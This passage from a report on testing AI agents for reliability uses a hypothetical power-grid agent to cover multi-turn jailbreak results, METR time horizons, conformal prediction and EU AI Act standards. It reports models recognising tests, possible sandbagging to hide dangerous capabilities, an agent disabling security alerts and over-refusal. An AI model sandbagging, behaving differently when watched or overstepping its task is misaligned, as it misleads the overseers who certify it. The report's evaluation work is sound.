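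| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Yes: similar metrics, kept separate | Yes: repeated runs | Minimum results, to be set before the runs | No; it is a proposal |
| *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* | Partly: clear for recoverability, less so for governability | Partly: general methods for testing and monitoring | None | No |

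## Behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover

The grid company has to infer from test results how the grid agent will behave next winter. Every approval of an AI system relies on a similar inference from tested to untested conditions. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment and asking what the evaluators measured and what claims the result supports. For example, the 3,000 simulated stops don't support any claim about how the agent would behave in storms, which are outside its operational design domain.

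### How test results stop applying

Distribution shift is a change in the mix of situations between the test and actual use. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous order in 0.1 per cent of ordinary sequences and 10 per cent of storm sequences. If storms make up 1 per cent of the test, the agent fails in about 0.2 per cent of runs. In a winter when storms make up 10 per cent of the work, it fails in 1.1 per cent, more than five times as often. The company can work out this new total only if the laboratory has tested storms and reports the two rates separately.

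A hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how far performance can drop. Its developer, Epic, had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a figure of 63 per cent across about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital relying on Epic's figures would still have been badly misled.

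Changing the interface alone can change a model's behaviour. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found kinds of misuse in graphical interfaces that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. New users also give instructions that nobody tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

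### What single-prompt tests miss

Many safety tests send a model one prompt and record whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, recommends ways to make tests better. In one of its examples, which Business Standard describes, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the user's intention.

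Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately even once. A standard based on this method would have to set the length of the conversation, because longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. A model that responds inappropriately to 1 per cent of user messages, independently of the others, would fail about 18 per cent of conversations with 20 user messages.

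Scoring models by refusal rate can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while leaving a person in crisis without help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The grid company has the same problem, because an agent that refused every switching job would never give a dangerous order but would be useless.

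The networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single-prompt attacks and with attacks spread over a conversation. The two tests ranked the models differently, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rates below come from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 prompts, so the last column shows the expected success rate for 4.8 independent single-prompt attacks.

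| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Expected from 4.8 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 16 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 per cent | 24.7 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1 per cent | 88.3 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 per cent | 30.9 per cent | 99 per cent |

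This comparison is rough because the prompts in the two tests may have differed in difficulty. But it suggests that repeated attempts alone could explain the whole increase for Claude Opus 4.6 and about half of it for GPT-5.4, which seems weaker against gradual persuasion in particular.

Cisco proposes that a developer review a model manually before deployment if the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models. This threshold is close to a pass mark, but it wrongly measures the gap between the rates instead of how high they are, so a model that attackers defeat 60 per cent of the time in both tests would need no review.

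Models can also fail in conversations where there is no attacker. Neely (2026), in *The brief decides the outcome (Microsoft Research)*, describes a study by Microsoft and Salesforce of 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell by 39 per cent on average when the details of a task arrived gradually instead of all at once. The models committed to early assumptions and did not recover when corrected later. The grid agent might likewise stick to its original plan if an engineer mentions only in the fourth message that a crew is working on a line. Its tests should therefore supply some facts late.

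### How reliability shortens the tasks a model can do

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The horizon measures difficulty, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for four hours.

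On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven.

METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a fault in the test makes one task in 100 impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 99 per cent.

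The curve still gives an idea of the scale. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, then

> Success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The two published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 give β ≈ 0.58.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80 per cent | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
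| 90 per cent | 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95 per cent | 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99 per cent | 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The extrapolated values depend heavily on the shape of the curve, so they are not suitable as limits. But they do show that a horizon measured in hours is a poor guide to whether a system can do work that must succeed 99 times out of 100.

Even the 50 per cent figure is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. With a larger set of tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours. The larger set also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57 per cent, although the models hadn't changed.

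Horizons have been growing quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99 per cent horizon started at 7 seconds and doubled every four months, it would reach half an hour after about two years and eight months.

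But METR's older tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different horizons. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

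Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company isn't conclusive, but the grid company would be wise to time its own engineers on its own plans and fit a separate curve.

### Models that recognise a test

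Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published evidence that this awareness can increase during training. In an experimental run at OpenAI, the share of test cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

Anthropic has since looked for this recognition inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. Internal signals connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which are based on what the model wrote.

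In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the concern that a model behaves well only while it is being watched. Models with better test results also tended to do better in real use, so a test may rank two models correctly but give the wrong failure rate for both.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. That matters for the statistics. If the grid agent recognised 43 per cent of its 3,000 stop tests, and those runs revealed nothing about real use, only 1,710 would count. Without a missed stop, the upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent. Any recognition that the laboratory failed to detect would raise it further, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists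 the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes among its limitations.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible that a model would hide a dangerous capability to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. This possibility makes a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities weaker evidence of safety.

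One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the tools. Small inconsistencies in the simulated replies can still reveal that the conversation is a test, and newer models are better at spotting them.

Researchers can also intervene in the model. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Such an experiment can estimate the effect, as Cheema asks, but only if the researchers have found the right signals.

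More simply, the grid company could feed the agent live measurements and real maintenance tickets, record its orders and let the engineer do the switching. The inputs would contain no artificial clues at the start of a sequence. But once the engineer didn't follow one of the agent's orders, the grid would no longer match the agent's plan, and the agent might notice.

### Keeping a system inside its tested domain

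An operator can rely less on extrapolation from test results by using the system only in conditions like those tested. This requires a precise operational design domain and a monitor, separate from the model, that detects when conditions fall outside that domain. European approval rules for driverless vehicles, for example, require the driving system to detect the limits of its domain.

A fixed rule can easily check some limits, such as whether all main lines are in service and whether a storm warning is in force. It should also check whether conditions are expected to stay within those limits until the sequence ends, because a warning that arrives after the third of seven breakers leaves the engineer with a half-finished sequence. Sensors can't show whether a maintenance ticket is unlike any in the tests, so engineers use statistical detectors that score how unusual an input is.

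Detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was of that collection. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photographs.

A domain monitor needs its own test to measure how often it misses departures from the domain and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of switching jobs fall outside the domain, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them but also stops 5 per cent of ordinary jobs. In 1,000 jobs, or 50 days of work, it would catch nine of the ten departures and raise about 50 false alarms. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real, and an engineer might soon start to dismiss them.

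### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. It works with any model and needs no assumption about how the model's errors are distributed. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

Suppose the grid agent predicts how much power a line will carry after a switching step, and the company wants a range that contains the true value 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the method, the company:

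1. collects *n* past predictions that played no part in training the model;
2. calculates the size of each error;
3. sorts the errors and takes the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × 0.9⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up;
4. adds that error to each new prediction, and subtracts it, to get the range.

With 19 past predictions, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the errors, in megawatts, are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 21 and 40. The eighteenth is 21, so if the agent predicts 180 megawatts for the next step, the range is 159 to 201. The agent may proceed if the line can carry 210 megawatts, but has to ask the engineer if the line can carry only 195.

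The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any place among all 20 errors. The chance that it is one of the 18 smallest is therefore 90 per cent. In general, for an accepted miss rate α and *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

> P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the old and new cases would be equally likely in any order. A storm breaks this assumption. If every error doubled, the range of plus or minus 21 would cover only the steps whose error was 10.5 or less before the storm. In the example, 12 of the 19 errors are that small, so coverage would fall to roughly 60 per cent without any warning from the method. The agent's own switching can also break the assumption, because each switching order changes the grid for the next prediction.

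The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of case separately. If the ranges were always right on the 90 per cent of days with ordinary weather and always wrong on the rest, coverage would still be 90 per cent. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over the different sets of past cases the company might have collected. With only 19 past cases, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the true coverage is below 77 per cent. With 1,000, there is the same chance that it is below about 88 per cent. A 99 per cent range needs at least 99 past cases, and a 99.9 per cent range at least 999.

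*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a version for changing conditions. This version widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near its target without assuming exchangeable data. But in the first hours of a storm, there could still be a run of misses before the range became wide enough.

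### Predicting success task by task

METR examined tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An operator who could tell beforehand which group a task belonged to could safely hand over much more work.

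*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting whether a model will succeed on a new task. A language model rated the demands of about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written criteria for 18 scales such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. A tested model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A separate statistical model uses a new task's demands to predict whether the tested model will succeed. Its predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were right about 88 per cent of the time.

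Whether 88 per cent is good depends on how often the AI succeeds. If the grid agent completes 90 per cent of its plans, someone who always predicts success is right 90 per cent of the time but never identifies a failure. Suppose instead that a predictor correctly identifies 88 per cent of the successes and 88 per cent of the failures. Among 1,000 plans, it would send 196 to the engineer and leave 804 with the agent, of which 12 would fail. The failure rate among plans left with the agent would be 1.5 per cent, down from 10 per cent without the predictor, a large improvement but still far above one in 1,000.

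The method can apply to tasks that weren't tested, because a new task may have familiar demands. It can't help if the task has a demand that the scales don't cover, such as knowledge of a wiring fault peculiar to one substation. Human judgment of difficulty isn't a dependable substitute. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the language models they tested made errors even on the tasks easiest for people. The grid company therefore can't assume the agent is safe on every plan its engineers consider simple.

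### Hidden test sets

A model may have seen the test questions during training, a problem evaluators call contamination. It can then score well by remembering answers, so its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new tasks. Anthropic therefore recommends new and varied test data. Keeping the questions secret also helps, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes a Canadian argument for sharing evaluation methods openly while withholding sensitive data.

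NIST has long tested face-recognition software by running it on photographs that the developers never see. An independent laboratory could likewise test agents on unpublished switching plans. If an agent completed 90 per cent of the published plans but only 75 per cent of equally difficult hidden ones, familiarity with the published set would be a likely explanation.

Scores on a hidden set become less reliable if developers can submit repeatedly. Suppose 20 versions of an agent are equally good and complete 80 per cent of all plans. On a hidden set of 100 plans, the best of the 20 would score about 87 per cent by luck. The laboratory would need to limit submissions or replace the plans regularly. Secrecy also makes faults in the test harder to find. Outside researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks.

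Hidden questions protect against memorised answers, but a model can still recognise that it is in a test without having seen the questions.

### The four questions

The methods for untested conditions come with clear quantities and procedures, but they leave the pass mark to whoever uses them.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain monitoring | Yes: missed departures and false alarms | Yes: expose the system to conditions outside its domain | The user sets it | EU rules require driverless vehicles to recognise their limits |
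| Conformal prediction | Yes: share of ranges that contain the true value | Yes: compare with past errors | The user sets it | No |
| Task-level prediction | Yes: predicted chance of success for each task | Yes: rate the task's demands | None | No |
| METR's time horizons | Yes: task length at 50 or 80 per cent success | Yes: tasks timed with human experts | None | No |
| Anthropic's recommendations | Partly: harmful answers and needless refusals | Yes: simulated conversations | None | No |
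| Cisco's proposal | Yes: gap between two attack success rates | Yes: single prompts and conversations | More than 15 points triggers a manual review | No; it is a proposal |
| NIST's sequestered face-recognition tests | Yes: error rates | Yes: NIST runs the software on hidden data | None in the test itself | Only if a law or contract requires it |

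## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The EU AI Act requires pass marks for high-risk AI systems but leaves providers to set them. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. Technical standards will fill in the details of the Act, but the draft standard on risk management also leaves providers to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

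A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The grid agent would therefore probably be high-risk. General-purpose models have separate rules.

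### Testing against thresholds the provider chooses

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its intended purpose.

The grid agent's provider could choose the share of missed stops as its metric and one in 1,000 as its threshold. A competitor could choose one in 100 for a similar agent, and both would have defined a threshold in advance. An authority could object that one in 100 isn't appropriate for a power grid, but it would have no official figure to cite.

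Article 9 doesn't specify a number of test runs or a level of confidence either. A provider could set a threshold of one in 1,000 and then run only 100 sequences, far too few to show that the system meets it.

### Human oversight and the two-person check

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Much of this depends on controllability, as defined in ISO/IEC TS 8200. The Act doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop, or what share of its errors an overseer must catch.

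The article's only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

A second reviewer adds more protection when the two decisions are more independent. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. At that error rate, one reviewer would confirm about 140 of 1,000 false matches. Two fully independent reviewers would both confirm about 20. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same poor image misled both,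 they would both confirm about 80. An organisation could comply with the two-person rule in either case, so it would still need to measure how many false matches its reviewers confirm.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, for example through data poisoning or adversarial inputs. The Act sets no maximum failure rate or attack success rate.

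The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. This helps a buyer only if competing providers use the same metric. Suppose each of the grid agent's orders has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. It would then get a whole sequence of seven orders right 93 per cent of the time. Two providers with equally good agents could therefore advertise different accuracies, 99 per cent if they count single orders and 93 per cent if they count whole sequences.

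The EU AI Act has no article devoted to predictability. Its closest requirements are for consistent performance and declared accuracy, and neither makes providers check that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate.

For most uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment. An independent body must assess biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. The grid agent's provider would therefore choose the metric, the threshold and the number of runs, and then decide whether the agent had passed. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but Article 9 sets no common threshold for them to enforce.

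### From a request to a presumption of conformity

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. They accepted a first request in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request.

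The new request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". For accuracy, they must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" metrics and levels, so providers generally choose the numbers themselves. Where justified, the drafters must also establish metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system, so a standard could contain figures for a particular use.

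The deadline is also unclear. The decision gives 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision, but timeline slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026.

A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. National standards bodies then comment and vote on the drafts in a stage called the enquiry. For the quality management standard, the enquiry lasted twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

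After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law and may then cite it in the Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect under the Act until it is cited, when the presumption of conformity applies. According to the Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that a system does not conform.

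This shift matters most when a standard lets the provider choose the threshold. If the Commission cited the risk management draft in its present form, a provider could follow it, set a lenient threshold and still be presumed to comply with the law. Authorities could act against a system that presents a risk even if it complies with the Act, but they would have to show the risk themselves.

### Status of the standards

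Only one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole process. Its entry in the iTeh standards catalogue shows that national bodies finished voting on 11 June 2026. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the trade portal Ingenieros.es.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Status in the second half of 2026 |
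|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published; reported as cited in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft submitted for enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft submitted for enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Under development in July |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German comment period closed on 7 October |
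| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | German project opened in August |
| No separate number listed | Robustness | 15 | Formerly in a joint draft with accuracy |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft submitted for enquiry in May |

The part numbering of prEN 18229 ("pr" marks a draft) has changed, so older descriptions are misleading. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2025), listed Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with comments closing in January 2026. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as covering transparency and included no general draft on accuracy or robustness. The German standards body, DIN, has since opened a project for a Part 4 on accuracy, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

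Standards are therefore furthest behind in the areas where a failure rate would fit most naturally. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, including its responsibilities, records and handling of changes. A company that follows it gains no presumption that its AI system is accurate, secure or easy to oversee.

Some narrower projects could supply common metrics. Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, and international drafts on measuring the performance of classification and language systems. If the drafters agreed on one definition of accuracy for each task, two providers could no longer report the same performance as 99 per cent accuracy in one case and 93 per cent in the other.

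### Pass marks in the draft texts

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The criteria must cover each remaining risk and all the remaining risks together. The draft's contents also include a test plan, test monitoring and an annex on the evidence that supports the criteria.

This is a demanding process, and better than letting a company decide after the test what it will tolerate. But under the draft's definitions, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", and performance can rest on qualitative findings. A provider might conclude that it doesn't need a confidence interval, which would make the Act's "probabilistic thresholds" much weaker. The chapter on testing may be stricter, but it is not in the free sample.

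CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate. Its contents list covers tests for data poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, as well as assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Any pass threshold would most likely be in the clause called "Acceptance criteria". That clause is behind a paywall, but it shares a page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain detailed limits for different systems and attacks.

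The cybersecurity draft also lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", provided it justifies them in its documentation. Some flexibility is sensible because defences against attacks such as prompt injection are still immature, but two providers could then follow the same standard and have very different levels of protection. A maximum attack success rate, measured with a fixed number of attempts, would limit that difference without prescribing a particular defence.

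The human oversight draft covers several of the right quantities. The contents list in DIN's copy of the draft (2026) includes the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and functions for overriding an output or moving to a safe state. It also includes a section for cases where people can't intervene in real time, which would apply to an agent that sends orders faster than an engineer can read them, and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other in biometric identification. The section on automation bias testing is less than a page long, so the provider probably has to design the experiment and decide how many missed errors are too many.

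The logging draft shows that a general standard can tie a precise duty to the severity of harm without using a number. If the harm could be irreversible, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the grid agent, this could mean keeping a record of every order until the effects of a blackout on hospital patients are clear, and an auditor can check whether that record still exists.

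### Faster drafting and later duties

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Working groups would give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry.

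If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote. They would then deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. A hospital or trade union that used the enquiry to ask for a maximum error rate could therefore get no response before the standard is published. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a later timetable also set strict time limits for resolving comments.

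The law firm CMS reports that critics think the smaller drafting group threatens the principle of consensus, and that some of CEN-CENELEC's own drafters expected the faster process to do serious harm. Supporters reply that the public enquiry is still open to everyone. Both points are fair, but the enquiry offers less protection when comments can be addressed after publication.

The drafting still fell behind the Act's timetable, under which the main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. To allow time for the standards, the EU postponed these duties through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

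The schedule may leave little time to spare. CEN plans to publish its logging standard, now a draft, on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties begin, and the Commission still has to review it before it can cite it. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need an extension. Providers must comply from the new dates even if the standards aren't ready, but they would have no presumption of conformity in areas without a cited standard.

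The postponement also affects systems already in use. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the grid company started using its agent in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design, it could avoid the new duties indefinitely. Replacing the underlying model might bring the agent under the rules, which gives the grid company a reason to delay a supplier's upgrade even when the newer model is safer.

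### Who should fix acceptable risk levels?

Fixed levels would let buyers compare providers' evidence directly and give authorities a limit to enforce. For example, every provider of grid agents might have to show fewer than one missed stop in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Careful providers would also gain, since competitors could no longer save money by choosing an easier threshold and running fewer tests.

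The main technical objection is that the uses vary too widely. JTC 21 is writing standards for systems that sort job applications as well as systems that operate power grids. A missed stop has no equivalent in recruitment, where the harm may be that qualified people from one group never get an interview.

Drafters could still set levels for well-defined uses, as the Commission's request allows. The EU has already moved towards this by giving an indicative fatality rate for driverless vehicles.

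The objection about democratic mandate is harder to answer. Deciding how many false matches the public should accept from a face-recognition system is a political choice, and JTC 21's experts aren't elected. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the law would leave value judgments to standards bodies that have little experience with fundamental rights. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for the process to be more open.

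The cost of access adds to the problem. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human oversight draft, which is a small sum for a provider but a barrier for someone who only wants to know which rules protect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission's request for the AI standards acknowledges that people may ask for access to them.

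If the standard leaves out the level, the provider makes that political choice, with no more of a mandate than JTC 21 and a financial interest in the answer. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to make such decisions have the information they need. Hospitals considering Epic's sepsis model, for example, would have benefited from seeing other hospitals' results measured in the same way. But disclosure alone doesn't stop a buyer from accepting a poor result, and the people at risk are often not the buyers.

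Work would be better divided if standards bodies defined the metric, the test and the required confidence, and a public authority set the level for each high-stakes use. The Act may already provide a way to do this, because the Commission can adopt common specifications if the requested standards are late or inadequate, and these create the same presumption of conformity. For the grid agent, JTC 21 could describe how to test a stop command, and the Commission, advised by energy regulators, could decide how many missed stops are acceptable. The public would then know who had made such decisions, although they would still be slow and open to lobbying.

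### The four questions

The Act creates a binding duty to test, while the available texts leave most of the numbers to providers.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | The provider chooses it | Partly: testing is compulsory, but the method is open | The provider sets it in advance | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
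| AI Act, Article 14 | Only the number of reviewers for biometric matches | No | Two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | Yes, from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy metrics that the provider chooses | No | An "appropriate level" | Yes, from the same dates |
| EN 18286 | No: it covers the provider's organisation | Reviews and audits of the organisation | None for the AI system's performance | No; it is one way to comply |
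| prEN 18228 | The provider chooses it | Partly: a test plan and report | The provider sets it | No; it is a draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Partly: it covers reaction time and automation bias | Partly: it includes testing for automation bias | None in the free text | No; it is a draft |
| prEN 18282 | None with a figure in the free text | Yes: several kinds of attack test | Acceptance criteria are in the paid text | No; it is a draft |

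## Approval rules for medical devices, weapons, US agencies and Chinese AI services

The EU AI Act lets providers choose their own thresholds, but some other approval rules give that decision to someone else. A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States discusses its targets with the regulator before the trial. Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon, and they decide how reliable it has to be. US civilian agencies must test their most consequential AI systems but set their own pass marks. In China, a standards committee has set pass rates for chatbots and other generative AI services open to the public.

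### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medical device, including software that makes a diagnosis. It has no general accuracy requirement for AI, and the evidence it asks for depends on how new and risky the device is.

A company can get 510(k) clearance from the FDA by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Most AI devices take this route. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo review, in which the FDA judges the evidence without comparing the device to an earlier one and writes rules for later devices of the same kind. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires the most clinical evidence.

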